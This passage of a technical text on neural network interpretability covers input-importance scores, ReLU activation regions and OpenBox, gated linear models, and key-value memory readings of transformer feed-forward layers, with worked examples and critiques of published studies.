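The network started with the 15 previous values as inputs and five hidden units. Repeated pruning by the shuffling test left exactly the three correct inputs, with connection weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 under the better of two training methods. The pruning also removed every hidden unit, which was correct for a linear process. The remaining network had one weight per input, so the close match is little evidence of how well the connection weights score works with a hidden layer.

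At an earlier stage of the same pruning, the network still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. Its largest connection weights, about 3.5 each, belonged to xₜ₋₁₂ and xₜ₋₁₃, which play no direct part in the process. Yet its error was 0.542, against 0.544 for the correct network, and plots of the two networks' outputs almost coincided. Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship and that this could not be detected from prediction error. The weights may be misleading too, since the plots should have diverged if the predictions had depended so heavily on those two inputs.

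Connection weights are still used, including for networks with more layers. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applies them to gene-activity data and calls the method reliable, while noting that no measure of importance is a gold standard. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* still uses Garson's method, but with yet another formula, which multiplies each weight by its own sign. This is the same as taking the weight's absolute value.

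### Scores that ignore the data

The cancelling network shows why no score based on weights alone can be enough. Here is its output on four inputs:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Units on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both | 2 |
| (1, −1) | both | −2 |
| (−1, 1) | neither | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | neither | 0 |

The connection weight of x₁ is 0, but x₁ determines whether x₂ has any effect. If x₁ stood for temperature and x₂ for food supply, each measured relative to its average, the network would model a species that responds to food only in warm water. An ecologist who dropped temperature because it scored 0 would miss this dependence. Garson's 75% doesn't show it either, since the figure would be the same if the water were always warm and temperature made no difference.

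Mak and Blanning identified part of the problem in 1998. Garson's and Yoon's measures leave out the slope of each hidden unit's activation curve. An input's effect on the output through a hidden unit is the product of the incoming weight, this slope, and the outgoing weight. Mak and Blanning used logistic units, whose activation is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is nearly flat at both ends. They averaged each unit's slope over the training data and multiplied the contribution of each path through the unit by that average.

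A small network in the NeuralNetTools documentation shows how much the slope can matter. Its first hidden unit has incoming weights 1.49 and 0.16, bias 13.12 and outgoing weight −0.52. The second has incoming weights −0.19 and −0.16, bias −0.11 and outgoing weight 0.81. The connection weights are −0.93 for the first input and −0.21 for the second. The package's version of Garson's algorithm gives them 72% and 28%.

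If the hidden units are logistic and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the bias of 13.12 keeps the first unit's activation almost exactly at 1, where its slope is around 0.000002. In practice this unit adds a constant. Only the second unit responds to the inputs, and its response is split 54% to 46% between the two variables, so they matter about equally. The large weight of 1.49 that determined both rankings has practically no influence.

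Averaging the slopes would fix this example but not the cancelling network. Each unit there is on for two of the four inputs in the table, so its average slope is one half and x₁ still scores 0. Raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is positive and reduces it when x₂ is negative, so the two effects cancel in any signed average over balanced data.

We can also measure importance by disturbing the inputs instead of reading the weights. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, proposed randomising the inputs one after another to find the proportion that each contributes. In a simple version, we could replace x₁ by 1 or −1 at random in each row of the table, and then do the same with x₂. The average absolute change in the output is 1 in both cases, so the variables tie. The average squared change is 2 for x₁ and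 4 for x₂. The ranking still depends on how we measure the change, but x₁ no longer appears irrelevant.

Weights-only scores can also disagree about networks that make the same predictions. On the SAS Communities forum, an employee of the statistics company SAS advised against them for this reason, since completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. An extreme case is the exclusive-or network worked out earlier, together with the second network that matches it on all nonnegative inputs. With s = x₁ + x₂, they are

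ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1)  and  −ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(1 − s) + 2

Each input's connection weight is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first network and −1 + 2 = +1 in the second. The score therefore reverses the direction of both variables.

The reversal comes from inputs with negative s, which the data may never contain. If we move far enough from the origin in almost any direction, each ReLU unit stays either on or off, and if we move far enough the opposite way, it stays in the other state. Each unit's product of weights therefore appears in the slope at exactly one of the two extremes, and the connection weight is the sum of the two slopes. In the exclusive-or pair, both networks have slope −1 at the positive extreme, but at the negative extreme the slopes are 0 and +2. So for ReLU networks the score measures a property of the function, though possibly one far outside the data.

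### Contributions to one prediction

A score that explains a particular prediction has to use the activations that the input produces. A natural method passes contributions forwards through the network, dividing each unit's activation in proportion to the terms of its pre-activation z. Any method that divides activations this way, forwards or backwards, is a case of the σ(z)/z rule for path contributions.

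In the cancelling network, this gives contributions of 0 and 2 for the input (1, 1), which match the connection weights. For (0.1, 1), only the first unit is on, and the contributions are 0.3 and 1. For (−1, 1), both units are off and both contributions are 0. A single ranking for the whole network could not show these differences.

The method is unstable near z = 0 with logistic units, as it is with softplus. A logistic unit's activation is 0.5 at z = 0, and the shares change sign there. Suppose the second unit, with z = 3x₁ − x₂, were logistic. On (0.34, 1), z is 0.02 and the activation is 0.505, which the proportional rule divides into about 25.8 for x₁ and −25.3 for x₂. On (0.33, 1), z is −0.01 and the activation is almost the same, 0.4975, but the shares are about −49.3 for x₁ and 49.8 for x₂.

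One remedy is to treat the activation at z = 0 as a constant and divide only the difference from it among the inputs. The ratio is then (σ(z) − 0.5)/z, which approaches 0.25 as z approaches 0. For the input (0.34, 1), the shares become 0.255 and −0.25, and the constant is 0.5. This removes the instability, but a sizeable part of the activation is no longer assigned to any input.

Even a stable and exact division of the output among the inputs can miss what an input does. In the cancelling ReLU network, x₁ has a contribution of 0 at (1, 1), yet lowering x₁ to −1 would switch off both units and reduce the output from 2 to 0. The contribution is calculated with both units kept on, so it leaves out the effect of x₁ on whether they are on.

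## ReLU networks as one linear model per activation pattern

Those contributions missed a part of x₁'s effect that is simple to describe geometrically. A ReLU unit switches on where its pre-activation w·x + b crosses zero. This boundary is a line when there are two inputs and, more generally, a hyperplane (a flat surface of dimension d − 1) when there are d inputs. The hidden units' boundaries divide the input space into regions, and all inputs in a region share an activation pattern, the list of which units are on.

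Inside a region the gates are constants. If we place them on the diagonal of a matrix G, with zeros elsewhere, the network becomes

f(x) = V G (Wx + b) + c = (V G W) x + (V G b + c)

This is a single linear model with weights VGW and intercept VGb + c. In other words, we can delete the units that are off and multiply out the rest. The cancelling network, ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), has four regions:

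| Units on | Region | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₂ > −3x₁ and x₂ < 3x₁ | 2x₂ |
| first only | x₂ > −3x₁ and x₂ ≥ 3x₁ | 3x₁ + x₂ |
| second only | x₂ ≤ −3x₁ and x₂ < 3x₁ | x₂ − 3x₁ |
| neither | x₂ ≤ −3x₁ and x₂ ≥ 3x₁ | 0 |

In the first row, x₁ has weight 0 in the linear model but appears in both inequalities, so it still affects the gates. Readers therefore need both the linear model and the inequalities to see how an input affects the output.

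### Extracting the models with OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this algebra into a method called OpenBox. It applies to trained networks of any depth whose activation functions consist of straight pieces. For a ReLU network, it goes through the training examples one at a time:

1. Run the network on the example and record the activation pattern.
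2. If the pattern is new, multiply the weight matrices together with the gates held fixed. This gives the weights and intercept of the linear model.
3. Write one inequality for each hidden unit, stating that its pre-activation is above zero if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. These inequalities bound the region, and any that the others already imply can be dropped.

In a classifier, the linear model produces the logits, so its weights show which input features raise the score of each class. The coefficients of the inequalities that define a region show why an input belongs to it.

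Chu and colleagues use "exact" to mean that the set of linear models is mathematically equivalent to the network, and "consistent" to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. OpenBox guarantees consistency only within a region, where every input gets the same explanation. The weights change abruptly between inputs on opposite sides of a boundary, however close together the inputs are, as they did in the exclusive-or network. In the table above, moving from the first row to the second changes the weights from (0, 2) to (3, 1).

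The experiments used small greyscale pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. One network separated ankle boots from bags, and another separated coats from pullovers. Each had 784 inputs and hidden layers of eight and two units. Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On 600 test pictures per task, LIME's models were slightly off from the network's predictions for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers. LIME's models also predicted some probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox matched every prediction because the algebra ensures it, so the comparison mainly measures LIME's error.

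They also compared each picture's explanation with its nearest neighbour's. With OpenBox the two explanations were identical for about half of the pictures, and LIME's were much less similar. In a third test, which OpenBox could have lost, they set the highest-weighted pixels of each picture to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. Zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed the prediction more on average, and changed more labels, than zeroing those chosen by LIME. The difference was larger for boots and bags. The network gave most of those pictures a probability very close to 0 or 1, so its output barely changed on the altered copies and LIME had little to fit.

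The linear models were exact, but for coats and pullovers their weights were cluttered and hard to understand. Chu and colleagues obtained clearer weights, which highlighted collars and shoulders, by retraining the network with sparse, nonnegative weights. Test accuracy hardly changed, at 86.7% against 86.8%. However, the clearer weights explain the retrained network, not the original one.

In the retrained network, a single region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training pictures of coats and pullovers, so the network is one linear classifier for nearly all of its data. That classifier was right on 89.4% of the pictures in its region, while an ordinary logistic regression was right on 84.7% of the whole training set. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network uses a "divide and conquer" strategy, setting aside the pictures that are hardest to separate. This can explain only part of the difference.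 Even if the logistic regression got all 126 of the other pictures wrong, leaving them out would raise its accuracy to only about 86%. The rest of the difference probably comes from how the two models were trained.

### Counting the regions

With two inputs, each new unit adds a line to the plane. The line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the kth line has at most k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Starting from one region, m lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) regions, which is 56 for ten units.

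The same argument works in any dimension. A new hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d − 1, which the earlier hyperplanes cut into pieces, and each piece again splits one region. If R(m, d) is the largest possible number of regions for m units and d inputs, then

R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1)

and the solution is a sum of binomial coefficients:

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

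C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. A network reaches the bound if its boundaries are in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. The earlier exclusive-or network has only three regions, one fewer than the bound for two units, because its two boundaries are parallel.

For 100 units, the bound is 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. With at least as many inputs as units, every activation pattern is possible, so 100 units allow 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. Each entry in a complete list of regions would contain a weight for every input and up to 100 inequalities.

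Such a list would also be very repetitive, because every linear model on it is a sum of the same 100 hidden-unit terms with different terms left out. For a network with several hundred inputs, a few tens of thousands of weights determine the whole list, so the hidden units are a far shorter description of the same function.

OpenBox avoids the full list by keeping only regions that contain training examples. The boots-and-bags network has ten hidden units and so at most 1,024 patterns, but its training examples fell into 78 regions. For the coats-and-pullovers network, the number was 23. Both networks are tiny, however. In a wide network with many inputs, each training example could easily fall into a different region, and the list would then be as long as the training set.

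### Separating the gates from the weights

The path contributions introduced earlier split the computation by path rather than by activation pattern, as a list of regions does. Lakshminarayanan and Singh sort the factors of these contributions into two vectors. For one hidden layer without biases, the neural path feature has the entry xᵢ gⱼ(x) for the path from input i through unit j, and the neural path value has the entry Vⱼ Wⱼᵢ. The output is the inner product of the two vectors, which we get by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

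Taking the inner product of the path features of two inputs x and x′ gives a measure of their similarity, the neural path kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ Σᵢ xᵢ gⱼ(x) x′ᵢ gⱼ(x′) = (x · x′) × (number of units on for both inputs)

In the cancelling network, the inputs (1, 1) and (0.1, 1) have inner product 1.1 and share one active unit, so the kernel is 1.1. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 2) have inner product 1 but share no active unit, so the kernel is 0. *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar, 2022) shows that deeper networks use the product of the numbers of shared active units in each layer.

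Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that training the weights of an extremely wide network amounts to prediction with this kernel, provided the gates stay fixed and the weights start at random, independently of the gates. The network's output for a new input is then based on the outputs for similar training examples, where similarity depends on shared active units. The result doesn't cover ordinary training, which also changes the gates.

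To find out how much the gates matter, Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, gave each hidden unit two weight vectors. One determines whether the unit is on, and the other computes its value. They chose the gate vectors at random and trained only the others. Even with random gates, their one-hidden-layer network can memorise n random examples with d inputs using roughly n/d units, or about one trainable weight per example. The best comparable guarantee for ReLU networks required about n²/d units.

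Random gates are often not enough for predicting new data. Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared them with gates copied from a trained ReLU network. In both cases they fixed the gates and trained the weights from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one convolutional network reached 67.1% test accuracy with random gates and 79.7% with copied ones. The ordinary ReLU network reached 80.3%. Gates copied early in training gave lower accuracy than gates copied later.

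The experiment suggests that training can find good weights again when given good gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh draw a broader conclusion, that almost all the useful information is in the gates, but the weights still had to be learned from the labels. The results also varied. In another convolutional network, copied gates gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for the ordinary network. On handwritten digits, random gates alone gave 96.0%, compared with 98.1% for the ordinary network.

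Lakshminarayanan and colleagues went further and removed the image from the weight network. A separate gating network still received the image and set the gates, but the weight network received the number 1 in place of every pixel. For one hidden layer, this changes the function to

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ(x) + c

where aⱼ is a constant for each unit. Every region then has a single constant output instead of a linear model. The networks in the experiment were deeper, but their outputs were constant within each region for the same reason. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed. A VGG-16 network, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights, reached 93.4% with the constant input, 93.5% with the image and 93.6% in its ordinary form.

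This is awkward for explanations that rely on the linear model, because in these networks knowing which region an image was in was enough. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues infer that researchers should interpret the gating network rather than the weight network. Their inference doesn't directly apply to an ordinary ReLU unit, where the same incoming weights set the gate and compute the value. But it suggests that the inequalities defining a region, which OpenBox also supplies, deserve at least as much attention as the linear model's weights inside it.

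Gates in a deep network are hard to interpret because they depend on earlier gates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore also tested a gating network without ReLUs, in which each gate depends only on whether a weighted sum of the pixels is positive. Accuracy fell to 87.0%. Gates in a network with one hidden layer already have this form.

### Explaining with only some of the active units

The linear model of a region adds up all the active units, including those that oppose the prediction. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, argue that this mixes incompatible messages, and they build explanations from only some of the active units. In their worked example, two first-layer units feed one second-layer unit, and all three are active on the input (1, 4). The path through one first-layer unit computes −x₁ + x₂, which is 3. The path through the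 other computes −x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is −1. Biases add 1, so the output is 3, and its positive sign decides the class.

The full linear model in this region is −2x₁ + 5, which doesn't include x₂. Lim and colleagues keep only the first path, because it supports the predicted class, and report that x₂ counts in favour of that class. This makes the explanation more coherent but less faithful, because the claim is true of that path but not of the network, whose output doesn't change when x₂ changes slightly.

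For real networks, their algorithm works backwards from the last hidden layer. In each layer it keeps a limited number of units that raise the predicted class's score by more than an average share. It then adds up the paths through these units to get a linear model, and multiplies the model's weights by the input to get a score for each pixel. Different paths can highlight different parts of a picture, such as a fox's eyes and its ear in one example.

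Lim and colleagues tested the scores by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order of decreasing score, and measures how quickly the network's performance recovers, so a higher result is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and a lower result is better. They compared their method with six others, including input × gradient, which in a ReLU network gives the terms of the full linear model.

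| | Full linear model | Best of the six other methods | Pathwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, VGG-16 | 0.883 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
| Insertion, ResNet-18 | 0.689 | 0.762 | 0.805 |
| Insertion, small CIFAR-10 network | 0.742 | 0.790 | 0.833 |
| Deletion, VGG-16 | 0.215 | 0.168 | 0.179 |
| Deletion, ResNet-18 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.179 |
| Deletion, small CIFAR-10 network | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.239 |

Lim and colleagues' method had the best insertion result on all three networks but never the best deletion result. On the CIFAR-10 network, four of the six other methods did better on deletion. It seems good at finding pixels that are enough to support a prediction, but less reliable at finding pixels that are necessary for it. The scores also vary with the number of units and layers in the path, which the user has to choose.

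The exact linear model did worse on insertion than one with units missing. It is exact only in the region that contains the complete image. A mostly blank image turns on different units and usually lies in another region, where that model no longer applies. Insertion and deletion measure behaviour across many regions, so a model that is exact in one of them can still score badly.

### Training as a choice among gated linear models

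The methods so far start from a trained network. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, use activation patterns to rewrite the training of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network as a convex problem. Ordinary training can get stuck at a local minimum of the error that is not the lowest, which cannot happen in a convex problem. Fiat and colleagues had noted that training becomes convex once the gates are fixed, since the output is then linear in the remaining weights. Pilanci and Ergen keep genuine ReLU units and make the problem convex by listing every possible set of gates in advance.

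Their patterns differ from OpenBox's. OpenBox records which units are on for one input, while Pilanci and Ergen record for which training examples one unit is on. With finitely many examples, only finitely many such patterns exist, whatever the unit's weights. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix of zeros and ones for pattern i. The problem is to choose vectors pᵢ and qᵢ for every pattern that minimise

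½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(pᵢ − qᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

Here y holds the target outputs, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The vector pᵢ stands for a unit with a positive outgoing weight, and qᵢ for one with a negative outgoing weight. So that the gates match the weights, pᵢ and qᵢ must give nonnegative pre-activations on the examples where pattern i is on, and nonpositive ones elsewhere.

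Suppose the data are two points, x = −1 and x = 1, both with target 1. A unit without a bias can be on for one point or the other, depending on the sign of its incoming weight. The convex problem fits a separate slope to each pattern. With a small penalty, the slopes are close to −1 and 1, so the fitted network is approximately ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x).

Pilanci and Ergen prove that the convex problem has the same minimum as ordinary training with weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared weights, if the network has enough hidden units. Each nonzero pᵢ or qᵢ becomes one hidden unit. On a dataset of five points, gradient descent often got stuck with eight hidden units and reached the minimum more often with 15 and 50.

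The computation required depends mainly on the number of input values per example. It grows exponentially with that number, but if that number is fixed, it grows polynomially with the number of examples. The five-point dataset has at most ten patterns. In another experiment, 106 images with 100 input values each could have up to about 8 × 10³¹ patterns, so Pilanci and Ergen used only a sample of them.

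They describe the result as a sparse mixture of linear models. Each linear model is one hidden unit's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight, and its gate is that unit's gate. Someone who could not interpret the hidden units would therefore find these models just as hard to read, and the experiments measured the training objective and accuracy, not readability. The formulation does clarify why weight decay favours networks with few distinct units, because the penalty pushes most of the vectors to exactly zero. It also removes the effect of the random starting point, although different solutions can still reach the same minimum.

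The term "mixture" can also be misleading, because several of the models usually apply to the same input. Their sum is the linear model that OpenBox would extract for that input's region.

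## Hidden units read as key-value memories

Each of those linear models comes from the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of one hidden unit. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that in a language model such a pair works like an entry in a look-up table, with the incoming vector as the key and the outgoing vector as the value. The proposal applies to feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

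*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes the general idea. A memory stores keys, which serve as addresses, and values, which hold the content. To retrieve something, the system compares a query with every key and returns a combination of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. In a neural memory, the version that Geva and colleagues use for comparison, the match is an inner product, and a function called softmax converts the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. If x is the query, the two formulas are

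neural memory: softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

feed-forward layer: f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is a key, and each row of V is a value. K is therefore the earlier W, and this V is the transpose of the earlier V. Geva and colleagues leave out the biases.

The formulas differ only in the function applied to the inner products, which is softmax in a neural memory and the ReLU in a feed-forward layer. Suppose three keys have inner products 2, 1 and −1 with the input. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while the ReLU gives 2, 1 and 0. If the third product rises to 3, the first two softmax weights fall to about 0.24 and 0.09, but the first two ReLU activations stay at 2 and 1. The softmax weights fall because they must sum to 1. Hundreds of units in a feed-forward layer can be strongly active at once, since their activations have no fixed total.

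*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives an example of how a single entry could work. If x represents "Eiffel" with one direction and "Tower" with another, a unit's key could be the sum of the two directions, and its value could be the direction for "in Paris". With a bias of −1, the unit would be on only if both words were present. Unit 2 of the exclusive-or network does the same calculation.

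### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 hidden units, so the model has 65,536 keys. They sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in total. For each key, they ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model and kept the 25 prefixes that most activated its hidden unit. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

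The annotators found at least one pattern for every key and an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 onwards. One key in the last layer, for instance, responded to passages about television shows. Geva and colleagues also deleted single tokens from the top prefixes of 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token affected the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which fits the annotators' labels.

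Finding a pattern for every key is a weaker result than it sounds, because a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 prefixes, only one annotator judged each key, and the top 25 prefixes are a tiny and extreme sample of the training text. The average of 3.6 patterns per key also suggests many keys are polysemantic, although some patterns overlap. For one key in layer 5, the annotator recorded both "ends with the word 'press'" and a connection with the press or news. The matching texts include players pressing a button and a company getting bad press.

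### What the values add

To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output embedding matrix, which converts the model's final vector into a score for each token. The resulting scores rank the whole vocabulary. If a unit stores what usually follows its pattern, its value's top-ranked token should match the token that followed the text that most activated its key.

In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. The agreement rate rose from layer 11 and reached 3.5%. A random guess from the vocabulary would be right 0.0004% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a few common words make up much of any text. Geva and colleagues also examined the 100 values with the most confident top tokens, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token matched the next token in at least one of the key's 50 top prefixes. The value that promoted "part"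 matched in 92% of its key's top prefixes, such as one ending in "in large", while the value that promoted "jail" matched in 4%.

A few units in the upper layers store something like a pattern and a prediction of what follows it, but most don't, at least by this test. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may use different coordinates from the output. If so, the output embedding matrix would not translate their values correctly, which could explain the lack of agreement in those layers, but we still wouldn't know what the values mean.

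### Readable entries with an unreadable sum

Geva and colleagues also studied how the entries combine, using 4,000 prefixes from held-out text. Typically, 10% to 50% of a layer's units were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In every layer, the top token of the layer's whole output differed from the top token of every value in at least 68% of cases.

This can happen even with two units. Suppose one unit's value adds 3, 2 and 0 to the scores of "cat", "dog" and "horse", and the other's adds 0, 2 and 3. Someone who read the values separately would label them "cat" and "horse". If both units have activation 1, the scores total 3, 4 and 3, so the layer's top word is "dog".

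We can follow the sum here because it has two terms, but we couldn't follow one with a thousand terms in a real layer, even if every entry had a clear label. The cases where at least one value did match the layer's output tended to be easy predictions. In 60% of them the correct next token was a common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the prefix had fewer than five tokens.

Something similar happens when a layer adds its output to the residual stream. Usually the stream's top token stays the same. When it changes, the new token is rarely the feed-forward layer's top token, and more often a compromise that neither the layer nor the stream had ranked first. In 66 of 100 such cases from the last layer, the top token changed to a word with an unrelated meaning, for example from "people" to "same". Geva and colleagues conjecture that the layer sometimes works as a veto, lowering the top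 token's score so that another token replaces it.

Two years later, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) described the values differently, as small updates that active units add to the vocabulary scores. These updates often promote a recognisable concept. Geva and colleagues used this account to reduce toxic output from GPT-2 by almost 50%. This account fits the composition results better than the look-up table does, because it doesn't require any single unit to hold the answer.

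### Objections to calling it memory

The word "memory" suggests that a model's factual knowledge is located in particular hidden units. Dai and colleagues (2022) argued that a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to search for grammar instead of facts. They found one unit in the language model BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those".

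Setting the plural unit to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that were not used in the search. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that tends to occur with plural nouns but is not grammatically plural, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that these units reflect which words occur together, and that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The effect was also small. Suppressing the units reversed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect form in at most 5.2% of sentences.

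They then tested ROME, a method that replaces a fact by editing the weights of a feed-forward layer. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

These failures are good evidence against calling the contents knowledge, but weaker evidence against the key-value reading. A phone book is a look-up table even though you can't use it to look up a name by number. If the layer matches keys to values, we should roughly expect an edit to change what follows one phrase and little else. The 5.2% figure is a bigger problem for the idea that a few units hold a fact, though it is unsurprising if hundreds of units combine to make each prediction.

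Theoretical results show that these networks can serve as memories. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-hidden-layer network that stores facts made of a subject, a relation and an answer. It recalls any one of the three from the other two, so it would pass a test of reversed facts. It needs three hidden units for every subject-answer pair, or 30,000 units for 100 subjects and 100 answers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) shows that, after a transformation of the inputs, gated networks can work as Hebbian memories, in which each stored fact adds the product of its value and its key to one large matrix. Each fact has a key, so the entries of this memory are the facts rather than the hidden units. Neither result shows that ordinary training produces such a memory.

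Another objection is that the query depends on the attention layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that attention heads learn to represent which sequence the model is reading, and that feed-forward layers convert this representation into features for predicting the next token. The memories may be in the feed-forward layers, but the keys alone cannot explain recall. *MemoryLLM* (2026) avoids this dependence on attention by training feed-forward layers directly on context-free token embeddings, so a given token always retrieves the same output. The paper does not show whether the layers of an ordinary model could be separated from context in this way without harming training.

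### Keys with several meanings

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, accept that most neurons are polysemantic and split their weight vectors into parts. They noticed that neurons with one clear concept tend to have high scores for a few tokens and scores near the average for the rest, which gives the scores high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, searches for a high-kurtosis direction close to the neuron's own vector. It then blocks the tokens that stand out in that direction and searches again, 50 times in all. Each direction it finds is called a "vocabulary channel". A gated unit has two keys and a value to split.

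To test the channels, a language model described each one, then wrote texts that did and did not match the description. A channel passed this fairly lenient test if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with a chance rate of 17% to 25%.

The split also revealed a weakness in reading only the texts that activate a neuron most, as Geva's annotators had done. Avrahamy and colleagues compared descriptions based on those texts with descriptions built from channels. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language model judge preferred the channel descriptions to those of the best text-based method in 63% to 69% of comparisons. Text-based descriptions seem to miss some of what a neuron responds to at moderate strength.

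Splitting a unit helps less on the output side. Different inputs can activate a unit through different channels of its key, but its value is a single vector, so whenever the unit is active, it adds all the channels of its value to the output in fixed proportions.

### Arithmetic neurons

Current studies often keep the key-value equations but choose units by their effect on the answer instead of by the texts that activate them most. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied how three Llama-3 models do elementary arithmetic. They built on a finding by Nikankin and colleagues (2025) that such models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each unit handles a simple property of the numbers. One unit might promote results from 50 to 59, and another might promote results that end in 7. The layer's summed output can then single out 57 even though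 no single unit stores that answer.

Naganna and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same units to solve a problem written as symbols, Python code or a word problem. To rank the units in the later layers, they measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed when they replaced a unit's activation with its activation on a different problem. Testing every unit this way would take too long, so they first estimated the effect as the change in activation times the gradient, then ran the replacement itself for the top 2,000 units in each layer. They counted units as shared if they ranked highly in all three formats.

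One test on Llama-3-8B kept the shared units and set the other hidden units in the later layers to their average activations. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 units per layer preserved nearly all of the correct answer's score. A second test removed only the shared units, and the score fell rapidly. Removing the same number of random units had little effect. Both tests left the attention layers and the earlier feed-forward layers unchanged, so the result concerns the last stage of the computation.

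For problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, they also copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, using roughly 50 units per layer. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit. The test is less conclusive than the recovery rate suggests, because both runs had the same operands and so the same correct answer. The late activations from the successful run may already have contained that answer, in which case copying them would repair the output whatever had gone wrong earlier.

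Naganna and colleagues also labelled each shared unit with the heuristics it seemed to implement. The labels overlapped substantially between formats, but on average only 30.6% of units had identical labels in all three. A unit can evidently affect the answer consistently across formats even if its labels change.

### Activation and contribution

A unit's response to an input doesn't determine how much the unit affects the output. In the exclusive-or network, the input (1, 1) gives unit 1 an activation of 2 and unit 2 an activation of 1, but their contributions to the output are equal in size, at 2 and −2.

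Integrated gradients, a general attribution method, gives the same contributions. It increases the hidden activations gradually from zero to their actual values and averages the slope of the output y along the way. The contribution of unit j is

Cⱼ = hⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hⱼ (αh) dα

where h is the list of activations, and the slope is evaluated at αh. In a one-hidden-layer network, y = Σⱼ Vⱼhⱼ + c, so the slope is Vⱼ at every point and the integral is also Vⱼ. This leaves Cⱼ = hⱼVⱼ, the activation times the outgoing weight, and the contributions add up to y − c. The starting point matters. If we started from a zero input instead of a zero hidden layer, each unit would begin at σ(bⱼ), and its contribution would be (hⱼ − σ(bⱼ))Vⱼ.

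In deeper networks, the later layers are nonlinear, so the slope of the output with respect to a hidden activation changes as the activation rises from 0. Suppose a unit's activation h affects the output through y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h). At h = 2 the slope is 0, so activation times gradient gives 0, even though raising h from 0 to 2 increases y from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients uses the average slope over that range, which is ½, and gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in y.

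### Decomposing contributions in image networks

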